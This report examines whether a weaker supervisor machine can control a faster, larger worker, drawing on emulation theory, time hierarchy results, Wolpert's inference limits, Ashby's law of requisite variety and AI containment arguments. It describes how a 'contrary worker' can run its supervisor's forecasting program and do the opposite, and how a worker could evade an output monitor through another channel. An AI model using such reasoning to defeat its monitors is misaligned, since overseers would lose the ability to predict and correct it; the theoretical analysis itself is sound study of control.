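# Whether a lower-capacity machine can fully control a higher-capacity one, and the role of emulation

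## The question and the terms it turns on

The question is whether a machine can completely control another that is faster or has more memory, and whether it would have to run a full-speed copy of that machine to do so. This is a problem in the theory of computation, and it also comes up in cybernetics (the study of regulation and feedback), operating system design and, more recently, arguments about artificial intelligence (AI). Alan Turing showed in 1936 that a single machine can imitate any other from a written description, so a copy is always possible in principle. But Turing's machine has an endless tape and unlimited time, whereas a real controller has a fixed memory and must act while its action still makes a difference.

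Stopping a process is different from foreseeing or steering it, but it is easy to switch between the two in the middle of an argument. A wall switch with only two states can stop whatever a supercomputer is doing, while a novice at chess can neither foresee nor dictate a grandmaster's moves. In this report, the supervisor is the machine that controls, and the worker is the machine it controls. The question concerns the case where the worker has the greater capacity.

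### Machines and their capacity

In the abstract, a machine is a set of states plus a rule for moving between them. A pedestrian crossing, for example, has a handful of states and a rule that fixes which comes next. *Computational Dynamical Systems* (2024) writes this as a map $T: S \to S$, where $S$ is the set of configurations. A configuration is everything about the machine at one moment that affects what it does next. Applying the map $n$ times to a starting configuration $s$ gives the configuration after $n$ steps, $T^n(s)$. A machine that takes input needs a rule with two arguments, $S \times C \to S$, where $C$ is the set of possible input values. At the crossing, these values indicate whether the button is pressed. A supervisor acts on a worker by choosing which values from $C$ to feed it, and the worker's own rule then determines its next configuration.

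"More powerful" can refer to three separate quantities. Memory is the number of states a machine can be in, and $n$ bits of storage allow $2^n$ of them. Speed is the number of steps per second. Bandwidth is the number of bits that supervisor and worker can exchange per second. In an introductory lecture, Snyder (1999) said that all computers can solve the same problems, so they compete on things like speed, memory and price. This is true as long as the weaker machine can always get more memory. A machine limited to a megabyte can't solve some problems however long it runs, which is a good reason to treat memory separately from speed. *A Bifurcation-Theoretic Framework for the Controllability of Emergent Intelligent Systems* (2026) likewise describes a controller by several coordinates, including how many kinds of disturbance it can tell apart and how long it takes to act.

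This report's running example, called the reference pair, is two machines with round numbers. The supervisor has 1 MB of memory, takes 1 million steps per second and can read one 64-bit word from the worker at each step. The worker has 100 GB of memory and takes 1 billion steps per second, which gives it 100,000 times the storage and 1,000 times the speed. The gap in the number of possible states is far wider, with $2^{8{,}000{,}000}$ for the supervisor and $2^{800{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ for the worker. The supervisor can read 8 MB per second, so it needs 12,500 seconds, or nearly three and a half hours, to read the worker's memory once. By then the worker has taken 12.5 trillion steps and may have overwritten everything the supervisor read.

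### Emulation, simulation and virtualisation

One machine emulates another when it reproduces the other's successive states and outputs step by step, under a fixed translation between the two machines' states. Apple relied on emulation when it changed the processors in its computers. Ribbonfarm's *Glitches, uh, find a way* (2018) recounts that the company spent years getting PowerPC machines to run programs for the older 68k chips, and later did the same for PowerPC programs on Intel machines, because people will not buy a computer that cannot run the software they already own. An emulator of this sort keeps a record of the old processor's registers and memory, and for each instruction in the old program, it updates the record as the old chip would have updated its own registers and memory. Apple had newer, faster machines imitating older, slower ones, which is the reverse of the arrangement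 in the reference pair.

A simulation reproduces chosen features of a system's behaviour, possibly coarsely and at a different speed. A computer forecasting the weather, for example, divides the atmosphere into boxes kilometres wide and keeps a few numbers for each box. It can get through ten days of weather in a few hours because it leaves out nearly all of the atmosphere's detail.

Virtualisation uses the real processor instead of imitating one. When a Linux laptop runs Windows this way, most of the instructions run directly on the laptop's processor at full speed. A supervising program, the monitor, steps in only at certain instructions, such as those that would change which parts of memory Windows may use.

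The literature uses "simulation" and "emulation" inconsistently. *Computational Dynamical Systems* notes that textbooks give no general definition of one system simulating another, but its own definition of simulation, which includes a translation between configurations, describes emulation. *Simulation Quantization* (2014) uses "simulation" for both, defining it as approximating a system's evolution to any desired accuracy, with exact reproduction as the limiting case. In *A theory of neural emulators*, Mitelut (2024) uses "emulators" for statistical models that learn to predict an animal's behaviour from recordings of its brain, with no account of the mechanism. These would count as simulations in the sense used above. Definitions also differ on speed. *What does it mean for a system to compute?* (2025) requires time to be the same in both systems for one to emulate the other, whereas an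 emulator in the ordinary sense may run a thousand times slower than the original and still be perfect, although that difference in speed is most of the problem for control.

### Four meanings of control

Suppose the worker in the reference pair writes and sends a hundred messages per second, each 1,000 bytes long. Every message has to pass through the supervisor, which holds a list of 500 permitted addresses and discards anything addressed elsewhere. Reading all the traffic takes 12,500 of the supervisor's million steps each second. That leaves nearly 9,900 steps to check each message's address, so the supervisor can keep up indefinitely.

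The supervisor then has specification control, meaning it keeps the worker's visible behaviour, or some chosen quantity, within stated limits. How useful this is depends on the limits. The supervisor could not enforce a rule against misleading messages, because it cannot test whether a message would mislead its reader.

The supervisor does not have trajectory control, which means deciding every state the worker passes through. The worker goes through ten million states in the hundredth of a second between two messages, and the supervisor decides none of them. Nor does it have predictive control, which means knowing what the worker will do before it does it, and allowing or stopping it accordingly. For a machine, "knowing" need only mean holding a correct description in memory. The supervisor cannot work out what a message will be until the worker has written it.

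The supervisor reads each message after the worker has written it and before the recipient sees it. This could be called foreknowledge of the delivery, but the supervisor doesn't need to predict what the worker will write. It only has to hold the message, which could have outside consequences once delivered, until it has finished its check. This works only for behaviour that has to pass through the supervisor. If the worker has another way to send messages, it can evade the address rule.

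Under resource control, the worker can use only what it has been given, and the supervisor can take it back. Gerald Popek and Robert Goldberg used this sense of control when they wrote about a monitor in a 1974 paper. A supervisor that allots the worker its disk space and its share of the line, and can withdraw either, has resource control even if it never inspects a message. Conversely, the address-checking supervisor may be unable to reclaim memory that the worker has filled. Predictive control can likewise exist without trajectory control. If the worker does nothing except send out the date at midnight, the supervisor can predict every message years ahead and block any of them without changing how the worker computes the date.

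Published definitions mostly describe the specification kind. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, say that system A controls system B if A can influence B to reach the subset of states that A desires. Any state in that subset will do, so the definition would amount to trajectory control only if the subset shrank to a single state at every moment. They add that people usually use "control" to mean control of a system's output. They distinguish this from control of its inner state, which they say is impossible unless the controller can infer that state from the system's inputs and outputs. Horsman, Stepney and colleagues (2026), in *When does a control system compute?*, similarly describe control engineering as using a separate controller to keep a plant within specific limits. Their examples include the thermostat and the centrifugal governor of a steam engine, in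 which a pair of spinning balls works a valve.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) moves further from the machine by defining control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. A goal here is a desired state of the world or a set of such states. A goal that would come about anyway does not count, so nobody controls the sunrise. This is also specification control, but the limits apply to the world, and the worker is only one of the things that might push the world outside them. On this view, people could keep control of what they care about without controlling the worker at all. That may be the more sensible thing to want, but whether people can have it is a different question from whether one machine can control another.

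### The argument

The case against a weaker supervisor runs as follows.

1. Full control of the worker requires knowing what the worker will do before it does it.
2. In general, only emulation of the worker gives that knowledge.
3. Emulation at full speed needs at least the worker's capacity.
4. So a lower-capacity machine cannot fully control a higher-capacity one.

The argument above is a reconstruction from steps that appear separately in several authors' work. The closest match to the full argument is about intelligence rather than capacity.

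The first step comes from Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, which defines complete control of an AI as the ability to predict its actions fully and to ensure that it meets safety requirements in every possible scenario. Because this definition includes both predictive control and specification control, it makes step 1 true by definition. If control means specification control alone, step 1 is a substantive claim, and the supervisor with its list of addresses already seems to count against it.

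The second step is close to what the physicist and software designer Stephen Wolfram calls computational irreducibility. Wolfram (2003), in *Stephen Wolfram Q&A*, says that a formula can give the Earth's position a million years from now without anyone tracing a million orbits, but he holds that such short cuts are not available in general. Wolfram (2023), in *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?*, argues that a system following simple rules can be as computationally sophisticated as whoever is trying to predict it, and that the only way to find out what it does is then to go through the same computation. He concludes that nobody can guarantee that such a system will never do anything bad. The principle behind this is Wolfram's own conjecture, and he adds a large qualification, that every irreducible system also has "pockets" of predictable behaviour, particular features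 that one can be sure of in advance. He therefore rules out predicting everything the worker does, but specification control may require predicting only one such feature.

*On the computational capabilities of physical systems part II* ties prediction and emulation together even more tightly. It counts one physical computer as emulating another if the first can "strongly predict" the second, which comes close to making step 2 a matter of definition.

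Step 3 requires a full-speed copy to have room for any state the original can be in and to change state as often. But a worker's program may use much less than the worker's full capacity. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, argues that advanced AI cannot be fully controlled, but allows that a fixed program for playing tic-tac-toe is controllable in every sense. Suppose that the 100 GB worker runs such a program, and that its reply depends only on the board. Each of the nine squares holds a cross, a nought or nothing, so there are at most 19,683 boards. A table with a one-byte reply to each would fit into the supervisor's single megabyte fifty times over, and the supervisor would have every move the worker could make before the game starts. *A Bifurcation-Theoretic Framework for the Controllability of Emergent Intelligent Systems* makes the same distinction when it requires a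 controller to cover the range of behaviour that the system actually shows. The argument therefore requires a worker that uses its capacity in ways no short table can capture.

Yampolskiy's conclusion is step 4 applied to AI, and *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion through computability theory. *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette*, an essay in the magazine Nautilus, summarizes the middle of the argument by saying that people would need intelligence on a par with a superintelligence's to know what it would do to achieve its goals.

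The closest variant of the full four-step argument is in Rudnick's *On the Logical Impossibility of Solving the Control Problem* (2019). Its main premise, the fifth of ten numbered lines, is that whoever limits what a superintelligent AI can do must be at least as intelligent as that AI. Rudnick concludes that no human can limit a superintelligence, since it is by definition more intelligent than any human. This conclusion is stronger than that of the four steps because it counts any limit as control. However, the fifth line doesn't explain why limiting something should take as much intelligence as that thing has, which steps 1 to 3 are meant to explain.

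Rudnick knows that the fifth line is false as a general rule. The fungus *Ophiocordyceps* makes an infected ant climb a plant and bite into a leaf, where the fungus then grows out of the ant's body. It controls the ant from the muscles, without entering the brain. A fungus is less intelligent than an ant, yet it produces the ant behavior it needs. Rudnick therefore restricts the line to superintelligences, but concedes that the true reason they should be an exception is unknown. He also considers a case in which people give an AI a goal while it is still no more intelligent than they are, and the AI keeps the goal as it improves itself. He classes this as "insignificant" control, but a weaker party would still be shaping a stronger one by acting early, without emulation.

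Rudnick's positive reason is a comparison with chess. No human can win a fair game against AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess and Go program, and he thinks that controlling a superintelligence is the same contest played over the whole world. He grants that a human might win by taking days over each move while AlphaZero had minutes, but dismisses this as a cheat, because outside the game only the laws of physics bind both sides. When an engineer wires two machines together, however, unequal terms are an ordinary design decision. The engineer can let the supervisor control the worker's clock. If the worker halts after every thousand steps until the supervisor restarts it, it no longer has a thousandfold advantage in speed.

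## What it costs one machine to emulate another, from 1936

Steps 2 and 3 of the argument concern a worker whose clock nobody else controls. According to step 2, the only general way to know in advance what the worker will do is to emulate it. According to step 3, emulating it at full speed takes at least as much capacity as the worker has. To test these steps, we need to know what an emulator must contain and how long it must run.

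### Turing's universal machine

A Turing machine has an endless tape of squares, each holding one symbol, and a head that sits over one square at a time. It also has a finite table of rules. At each step, the machine looks up the rule for its current internal state and the symbol under the head. The rule determines which symbol to write, which way to move the head and which internal state comes next.

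In 1936 Turing saw that such a table is text, so it can be written on another machine's tape. His universal machine starts with a description of some machine M and M's input. It keeps a record of M's internal state, tape and head position. For each step of M, it finds the matching rule in the description and updates the record. One fixed table of rules does this for every M, including machines whose own tables are thousands of times longer.

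A small machine can therefore emulate a large one, but M's entire memory has to be on the universal machine's tape, and each step of M takes several steps of searching and updating. With a disk of a little over 100 GB, the supervisor in the reference pair could emulate the worker perfectly. Suppose it needs ten of its own steps for each worker step, to fetch the instruction, identify it, carry it out and update the record. Emulating one second of the worker's running would then take 10,000 seconds, or nearly three hours, and emulating one day would take 27 years.

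### Definitions of emulation

Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, treats a computer as a rule that turns one string of bits into another or else runs forever. Computer $C$ emulates computer $D$ if there is a fixed string $x$ such that

$$C(x \otimes s) = D(s) \quad \text{for every string } s,$$

where $x \otimes s$ means $x$ followed by $s$. The prefix $x$ is like the emulator program that a user loads before running old software.

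Müller measures the difficulty of an emulation by the length of the shortest prefix that makes one computer behave like the other. He compares a simple universal computer with an odd one that has a million random bits built in. The odd computer prints those bits when its input is 0 and behaves exactly like the simple computer after a prefix of 1, so it needs only one bit to emulate the simple one. For the simple computer to emulate the odd one, the prefix has to supply the random bits, which almost certainly takes about a million bits. An emulator needs whatever information is built into the other machine, and a supervisor that lacks this information can't make up for it by calculating faster.

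This definition covers only final outputs, not time or memory, so a copy that produced the worker's answer a century late would satisfy it.

The definition in *What does it mean for a system to compute?* is closer to what control requires, because it follows the states along the way. Let the original machine have states $Y$ and a rule $g$, and let the emulator have states $X$ and a rule $f$. An encoding $\varphi$ assigns to each original state $y$ a set of emulator states, and the sets for different states never overlap. The emulator must satisfy

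$$f(t, t', \varphi(y)) \subseteq \varphi(g(t, t', y))$$

for every state $y$ and all times $t$ and $t'$. In words, put the emulator into any of the states that stand for $y$ and let both machines run from $t$ to $t'$. The emulator must end up in one of the states that stand for wherever the original has got to. The encoding uses sets because an emulator has bookkeeping of its own, so several of its states can stand for the same original state.

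Both sides of the formula use the same clock, which excludes the supervisor with the added disk. Wolpert and Korbel note in their paper that this could be relaxed by making the emulator's time a function of the original's. They also warn that a careless encoding can hide the real work. If the encoded starting state already contains the final answer, the emulator can do nothing and still satisfy the formula. They propose limiting how much computation the encoding and decoding may take. The table of tic-tac-toe replies also moves work earlier, since somebody has to compute its entries before the game. A supervisor can benefit from such a table only if the table fits in memory and somebody had time to make it.

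### How many states an emulator needs

Under the state-mapping definition, each worker state is represented by a set of one or more emulator states. These sets don't overlap, so the emulator must have at least as many states as the worker. The reference supervisor has far fewer, so it can't emulate the worker state by state.

However, this count includes differences between worker states that may never affect the worker's outputs, so the useful number for predicting outputs is smaller. Two worker states are behaviourally distinct if some sequence of future inputs would produce different outputs from them. Any machine that reproduces the worker's outputs on every input sequence needs at least as many states as the worker has behaviourally distinct states.

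To prove this, suppose the worker can reach $N$ behaviourally distinct states. For each state, choose an input sequence that leads the worker there from the start, and feed the same sequence to the emulator, restarting it each time. If the emulator has fewer than $N$ states, two of these sequences leave it in the same state. They leave the worker in distinct states, so some further inputs would make the worker's outputs differ between the two cases. The emulator gives identical outputs on those inputs because it starts from the same state in both cases, so it is wrong in at least one of them.

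The proof doesn't depend on speed, so an infinitely fast emulator with 1 MB of memory would fail too. Storing data on an external disk doesn't help, because the disk then counts as part of the emulator's memory.

Two workers with 100 GB of memory each can require very different amounts of memory to emulate, depending on their programs. The first saves bits at given addresses and returns them on request. Any two contents of its memory differ in at least one bit, and requesting that bit distinguishes them, so all its states are behaviourally distinct and an emulator needs the full 100 GB. The second receives a stream of bits, stores them, and after each one outputs whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. It has only two behaviourally distinct states, so an emulator can reproduce every output with a single bit of memory that flips whenever a 1 arrives.

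Strictly, the one-bit machine emulates a coarser version of this worker, in which all memory contents with the same parity count as one state. That is enough to reproduce the reports. The supervisor must also receive the stream, and it can take in at most 64 million bits per second. If the worker gets a billion bits per second, the supervisor falls behind even though it has ample memory.

Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, apply a similar bound to AI agents that learn. They model an agent as a finite automaton running inside a much larger computation, its environment. The size of the agent's internal state space limits its capacity, so there are sequences of inputs and outputs that it cannot produce. For the learning goal they study, such an agent does best if it never stops adapting to its recent experience. A small supervisor could similarly keep a rough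 model of what the worker is currently doing and revise it as the worker moves on. But that would be a simulation, and it could fail whenever the worker did something new.

Step 3's claim about memory holds for the store but not for the parity worker, although each fills 100 GB. Whoever wrote the parity worker knows that one bit is enough, but a supervisor given the program without an explanation may have no practical way to find that out.

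### Time and the factor of 1,000

The time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns first proved in 1965, is the best-known result about what machines can do with more time. Let $f(n)$ be a number of steps that depends on the input length $n$ and that a machine can count out on a clock. In the modern form of the theorem, there is a yes-or-no problem that some Turing machine can solve in about $f(n) \log f(n)$ steps, but that none can solve in a number of steps that grows more slowly than $f(n)$.

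The logarithm comes from the extra steps that emulation takes. F. C. Hennie and Stearns showed in 1966 that a machine with two tapes can emulate $T$ steps of a machine with any number of tapes in about $T \log T$ steps. For a billion steps, the logarithm to base 2 is about 30. The emulator needs the extra steps because it has to pack several tapes into fewer and move back and forth between their contents.

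The proof of the hierarchy theorem uses a method called diagonalisation to build a machine, D, that contradicts every faster one. D takes the description of a machine M as its input and runs M on that description, stopping it after about $f(n)$ steps. If M has answered yes by then, D answers no. Otherwise, D answers yes. Suppose a faster machine solved the same problem as D in a number of steps that grows more slowly than $f(n)$. If D receives that machine's description, padded with unused rules until the input is long enough for the machine to finish before D stops it, D gives the opposite answer. The two machines therefore don't solve the same problem.

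The same method works without a clock. Müller points out that no computer that always halts can emulate all the others that always halt. Suppose one such computer $U$ could. Define another computer that, on input $s$, runs $U$ on $s \otimes s$ and adds a bit to the output. This new computer always halts, so $U$ would have to emulate it through some prefix $x$. But then, when $s = x$, the output of $U$ on $x \otimes x$ would have to equal itself with an extra bit on the end. So a supervisor that always halts cannot emulate every worker that always halts, even with unlimited memory.

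The time hierarchy theorem compares rates of growth as inputs get longer, so it doesn't show whether a factor of 1,000 matters. The linear speed-up theorem shows that such factors can be removed. For any number $c$ and any Turing machine with at least two tapes that solves a problem in $f(n)$ steps, another Turing machine solves it in at most $f(n)/c + 2n + 3$ steps. The new machine packs many squares of the old tape into one square of its own, so that one new step replaces many old ones.

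With $c = 1{,}000$, the worker's speed advantage disappears in theory. But packing even a thousand binary squares into one requires an alphabet of $2^{1000}$ symbols and a correspondingly large table of rules. A real machine that handled a thousand bits per step would be a bigger machine than the reference supervisor, which handles 64, and the theorem doesn't increase that number.

Constant factors do matter on models closer to ordinary computers. Neil Jones showed this for a simple programming language, and Ben-Amram and Jones (1999) filled in the details of the proof and obtained explicit factors. In *The Linear Time Hierarchy Theorems for Abstract State Machines and RAMs*, Blass and Gurevich proved a version for random access machines, which have numbered registers and can access any of them directly. There is a constant $c$ such that, for every whole number $d$, some problem is solvable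 in $c \cdot d \cdot n$ steps but not in $d \cdot n$ steps.

Their proof again uses a program, the predator, that runs another program, the prey, and changes its answer. The predator works in lock-step, spending at most a fixed number of its own steps, the lag factor, on each step of the prey. Copying the whole prey program at the start would break this rule when the prey's run is very short, so the predator copies each register only when the prey first uses it. When the prey finishes, the predator adds 1 to its output. Blass and Gurevich don't give a value for the lag factor. The machine has 21 kinds of instruction and the predator has a short routine for each, so tens or hundreds of steps seem more likely than thousands. In that case, a thousandfold advantage is enough for the worker to solve some problems that the supervisor can't solve in the same time.

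The two sets of results don't conflict, because they count steps on different machines. Regan (1993), in *Machine Models and Linear Time Complexity*, observes that almost every two models define linear time differently, although nearly all define polynomial time the same way. *Linear Speed-Up, Information Vicinity, and Finite-State Machines* connects the speed-up theorem to how much stored information a machine can reach in a given time. On a single tape, the head can reach $2t + 1$ squares in $t$ steps. In a thousandth of the steps, it can reach about a thousandth of the squares, and storing more information in each square can make up for that. If memory branches like a tree, the number of reachable places roughly doubles with every step. Halving the steps then reduces that number to about its square root, and no fixed increase in density is enough to compensate. Feldman and Shapiro, whose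 work the paper discusses, argue that a realistic machine's reach grows at most with the cube of the time. Physical machines would then be more like those with tapes, but they would still need denser hardware to achieve the speed-up.

### The contrary worker

The diagonal proof also suggests a worker that the supervisor cannot predict. Suppose the supervisor has a forecasting program, F. The worker will output 0 or 1 one second from now, and F takes the whole second to forecast which. The worker has a copy of F and a description of itself. It runs F on that description and outputs the digit that F did not forecast.

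The timing is easy to work out. F takes 1 million supervisor steps. If the worker needs ten of its own steps to emulate one supervisor step, it gets through F in 10 million steps, which take 10 milliseconds. In general, if the forecast takes the supervisor $t_s$ seconds, the worker needs

$$t_w = k \, t_s \, \frac{v_s}{v_w}$$

seconds, where $k$ is the number of worker steps per emulated step and $v_s$ and $v_w$ are the two speeds. The trick works as soon as the worker is more than $k$ times faster. In the reference pair, the worker has 99 hundredths of a second to spare, and F with all its working memory takes up at most a hundred-thousandth of the worker's storage.

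A cleverer forecasting program F doesn't help. If F emulates the worker, it soon reaches the point where the worker starts running F, and F then has to emulate itself emulating the worker. To finish in time, F must stop emulating at some point and output a guess. The worker computes the same guess and does something else.

This depends on the worker having the supervisor's program and all the data that F uses. If F reads a thermometer that the worker can't read, the worker can't reproduce the forecast. Similarly, a supervisor that forecasts by tossing a fair coin will be right half the time if the worker has no access to the result. But if the worker has the rest of F, randomness can't raise the supervisor's accuracy above half, apart from sampling errors, because the worker could run F many times with its own random bits and output the digit that F forecasts less often. It has time for up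 to 99 more runs in the remaining 990 milliseconds.

No forecasting program can work on every worker, because a contrary worker can look up its own forecast and do the opposite. A payroll program doesn't do this, so the example doesn't show that payroll programs are unpredictable. A critic of weaker supervisors who relies on the example has to show that the worker in question could come to behave this way.

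A supervisor that acts after seeing the output avoids this problem. If the supervisor only checks the addresses on messages, the worker can run a copy of the checking program and learn in advance which messages will pass. The check is still correct, because the address is fixed once the worker hands the message over. The worker could use its copy to search for harmful messages that pass, but that would be a flaw in the rule about addresses, and predicting the worker better wouldn't fix it.

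A supervisor that controls the worker's clock can also get around the problem, by finding out what the worker will do before it does it. Suppose the supervisor stops the worker and emulates its next 1,000 steps, with no new input reaching the worker. If each step uses two words of memory, the supervisor needs to read at most 2,000 words, or 16 KB, of the 100 GB. At ten supervisor steps per worker step, the emulation takes a hundredth of a second. If the supervisor finds nothing wrong, it lets the worker take those 1,000 steps and stops it again. The contrary worker can't get ahead of the supervisor, because it needs 10 million steps to run F and the supervisor checks each batch of 1,000 beforehand.

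This lets a machine with 1 MB predict and control every step of a machine with 100 GB. The state-counting proof still holds, because the supervisor uses the worker's own memory for storage. But the worker now runs at most 100,000 steps per second, a ten-thousandth of its normal speed, which may be too slow for a machine bought for its speed.

### Computational irreducibility

Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility supports step 2 for systems whose future nobody can find faster than by following every step. Many systems aren't like that, including some that look unpredictable. One old recipe for pseudo-random numbers multiplies the current number by a constant $a$, adds a constant $c$, and keeps the remainder after division by a constant $m$:

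$$x \mapsto ax + c \pmod{m}.$$

Suppose the worker does nothing except apply this rule a billion times per second. Applying the rule twice has the same effect as applying one rule of the same form, $x \mapsto a^2x + ac + c$. Doubling again gives a rule for four steps, and thirty doublings give a rule for just over a billion. By combining these rules, the supervisor can compute in advance the number that the worker will reach after any given number of steps, even though the worker is a thousand times faster. Predicting the number one second ahead takes the supervisor a few hundred steps, or less than a millisecond. Predicting it a year ahead takes about 55 doublings.

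Rule 110 seems to be at the opposite extreme. It is a row of cells, each containing a 0 or a 1, and each cell's next value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbours. *What does it mean for a system to compute?* recounts that Wolfram argued, and Cook later proved, that an infinite row of these cells can carry out any computation a Turing machine can.

The time hierarchy theorem rules out any large general shortcut for predicting a universal Turing machine that emulates others efficiently. If a method could find the machine's answer after $t$ steps in about $\sqrt{t}$ steps, it could solve every problem that takes $t$ steps in not much more than $\sqrt{t}$, which the theorem excludes. (Predicting whether a machine will ever halt is harder still, since no program can do it in every case, a result also used in arguments about containing AI.) Irreducibility is therefore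 proven only for the worst case and for large savings, and a given program, started from a given state, may still have a shortcut.

A supervisor with spare memory can often speed up emulation slightly by looking up precomputed results in a table, but a table that fits in memory won't close the gap in speed. In Rule 110, the values of eight neighbouring cells four steps from now depend on the current values of 16 cells. A table with one byte for each of the 65,536 possible patterns takes 64 KB, which fits easily in the supervisor's memory, and one look-up replaces 32 cell updates. A table that replaced 1,000 updates per look-up would need about $2^{89}$ entries, more than any computer could hold.

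Step 2 is therefore sound as a statement about all possible workers, if "emulation" allows such modest savings. But it can be badly wrong about a particular worker, as with the pseudo-random numbers.

### Prediction and control without regard to speed

The contrary worker wins because it is fast. In *Physical limits of inference* (2007), Wolpert proved related limits that hold at any speed. He describes a device by two functions of $u$, the entire history of the universe. The setup $X(u)$ is how someone has configured the device, including the question it has to answer. The conclusion $Y(u)$ is its answer, $+1$ for yes and $-1$ for no. The framework covers observation and memory as well as prediction. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) gives the example of an agent who claims she can observe some quantity. If she is right, she can consider any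 question of the form "does it equal $L$?" before the observation and answer it correctly afterwards.

In Wolpert's terms, a device infers a quantity $\Gamma$ if, for each possible value $\gamma$, it has a setup that guarantees a correct answer to the question whether $\Gamma = \gamma$. He proves that for every device there is a yes-or-no quantity it can't infer. The states of the universe in which the device's display shows "yes" at a certain time evolve, under the laws of physics, into a set of states at a later time. If the device is asked whether the universe will be outside that later set, either answer is wrong. If it answers yes, the universe will be inside the set, and if it answers no, the universe will be outside. This holds even if the device has unlimited computing time or a program that contains the correct answer, and the proof doesn't rely on chaos or quantum uncertainty.

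Such a question is about the device's own answer, and a supervisor may never need to ask one. Wolpert's theorem about two devices is closer to the case of a supervisor and a worker. It shows that two devices can't both infer each other if they are independent, meaning that any setup of one is compatible with any setup of the other. If they could, someone could set up the first to give the same answer as the second and the second to give the opposite answer to the first, but no pair of answers satisfies both conditions.

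This rules out mutual prediction but still allows prediction in one direction, and capacity doesn't determine which. The contrary worker can predict its supervisor because it has the supervisor's program and the speed to run it. If the worker lacks that program, the supervisor may be able to predict the worker instead. Wolpert also gives a version for imperfect predictions, in which random guessing scores 0 and being right every time scores 1. If each device has two equally likely setups, chosen independently of the other device's, the product of the two scores is at most 1/4. So if the supervisor scores 1, the worker can score at most 1/4.

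Strong inference, Wolpert's counterpart to emulation, brings back a form of capacity. One device strongly infers a second if, for every setup of the second, the first can force that setup and also guarantee the right answer to either "is it yes?" or "is it no?" about the second's conclusion. This takes two separate setups in the first device for each setup in the second, so a finite device needs at least twice as many setups as the device it emulates. It therefore can't emulate a copy of itself, and two finite devices can't emulate each other. Wolpert proves that two infinite devices can't emulate each other either, though an infinite device may emulate its own copy.

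His definition of control also includes knowledge. A device controls a quantity if, for any question about whether the quantity has a given value, it can force either answer and its own conclusion shows that answer. If it can force the value without showing the answer, he calls this semi-control. Because control implies inference, no device can control itself, and no two independent devices can control each other, though one may still control the other.

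A wall switch semi-controls whether a supercomputer is running. If a lamp is added that can show the answer to either "is it running?" or "is it stopped?", the switch has full control of that one fact. This takes only four setups, one for each combination of switch position and question. Control requires knowledge, by step 1, but here the knowledge comes from forcing the outcome. The lamp is reliable because the switch's position determines whether the computer runs, so nobody has to emulate the computer.

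Each setup can force at most one value of a quantity, so controlling a quantity with $N$ possible values takes at least $N$ setups. The worker's memory has $2^{800{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ possible contents at a given moment. With 1 MB to configure, the supervisor has at most $2^{8{,}000{,}000}$ setups, so it can force at most a tiny fraction of those contents.

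## What a regulator must contain, from 1956

A supervisor with 1 MB can't dictate the full contents of the worker's 100 GB, but people who want to control a machine rarely care about every bit of its memory. In 1956 W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics, published the law of requisite variety, which describes how the range of responses a regulator needs depends on the outcomes its goal allows. Ashby used "variety" to mean the number of distinguishable possibilities, or the logarithm of that number. Later authors often take the law to mean that a controller must be at least as complex as the thing it controls. If they were right, step 4 of the argument would follow without any discussion of emulation.

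### The law of requisite variety

Ashby set out the law as a game on a table. Each row stands for a disturbance, each column for a response, and each cell holds the resulting outcome. The disturbance sets the row. The regulator sees the row and picks a column, aiming to keep the number of different outcomes small. No outcome may appear twice in the same column, so if the regulator always gives the same response, every change in the disturbance changes the outcome.

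One example is a clock with a single hand. The disturbance sets the hand to any of the 12 hours, and the regulator can leave it there or move it on by 4 or 8 hours. This game meets the condition, because the same move from two different hours always ends at two different hours. A good plan is to leave the hand alone at hours 1 to 4, move it on by 8 from hours 5 to 8, and by 4 from hours 9 to 12. The hand then always ends at 1, 2, 3 or 4.

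No plan leaves fewer outcomes. Each move reaches a given final hour from only one starting hour, so three moves can bring at most three starting hours to the same place, and 12 starting hours need at least $12/3 = 4$ places. In general, $r$ disturbances and $c$ responses leave at least $r/c$ outcomes. With variety measured as a logarithm, the division becomes a subtraction:

$$V_E \ge V_D - V_R,$$

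where $D$ stands for the disturbances, $R$ for the responses and $E$ for the outcomes. For the clock, 3.58 bits minus 1.58 bits leaves 2 bits, or four outcomes. To bring the hand to 12 every time, the regulator would need 12 different moves.

Ashby also proved a version for disturbances that keep arriving with different probabilities. It uses entropy, written $H$, which is roughly the average number of bits it takes to record a quantity. $H(R \mid D)$ is the entropy that the response still has for someone who already knows the disturbance. The law then becomes

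$$H(E) \ge H(D) + H(R \mid D) - H(R).$$

The right-hand side of the law equals $H(D \mid R)$. Under the column condition, once the response is known, the outcome is at least as uncertain as the disturbance, so $H(E) \ge H(E \mid R) \ge H(D \mid R)$, which proves the law.

The term $H(R \mid D)$ measures how much of the regulator's activity is unrelated to the disturbance. If the clock's regulator picks its moves at random, regardless of where the hand is, $H(R \mid D)$ equals $H(R)$. The two terms cancel, and the final hour is as uncertain as the starting hour. The three moves help only if the regulator can choose them based on the hand's position. Touchette and Lloyd turned this point into a general bound on control in 2000.

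### Which differences count

The law sets a strict limit if the goal distinguishes between all the worker's states. Suppose the worker's memory can start in any configuration, and the supervisor in the reference pair must bring the whole memory to one exact configuration with a single response. Suppose also that no response brings two different configurations to the same result. The supervisor can then remove at most 0.001 per cent of the memory's variety.

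A regulator needs less capacity to meet a wider goal. If the clock's hand only has to end somewhere from 1 to 4, those four hours count as one outcome, and a regulator with three moves has complete control, even though the disturbances and the moves haven't changed.

The number of responses a supervisor needs also depends on which responses are available. Suppose the worker can corrupt a 1,000-byte record by flipping any selection of its 8,000 bits, and the supervisor has to restore it by flipping bits back. Applying the same correction to two different corruptions gives two different results, so the column condition holds and the supervisor needs $2^{8{,}000}$ corrections. If the supervisor can instead overwrite the record with a backup, that response produces the same outcome in every row. It therefore handles every corruption, and the supervisor doesn't need to know which bits the worker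 flipped.

The supervisor that discards messages to unlisted addresses works like the backup. A 1,000-byte message can have any of $2^{8{,}000}$ contents, and the supervisor has only two responses, to deliver or to discard. If it discards a message, nobody receives it, whatever its contents. The column for that response therefore has the same outcome in every row, so the law sets no minimum on the number of responses.

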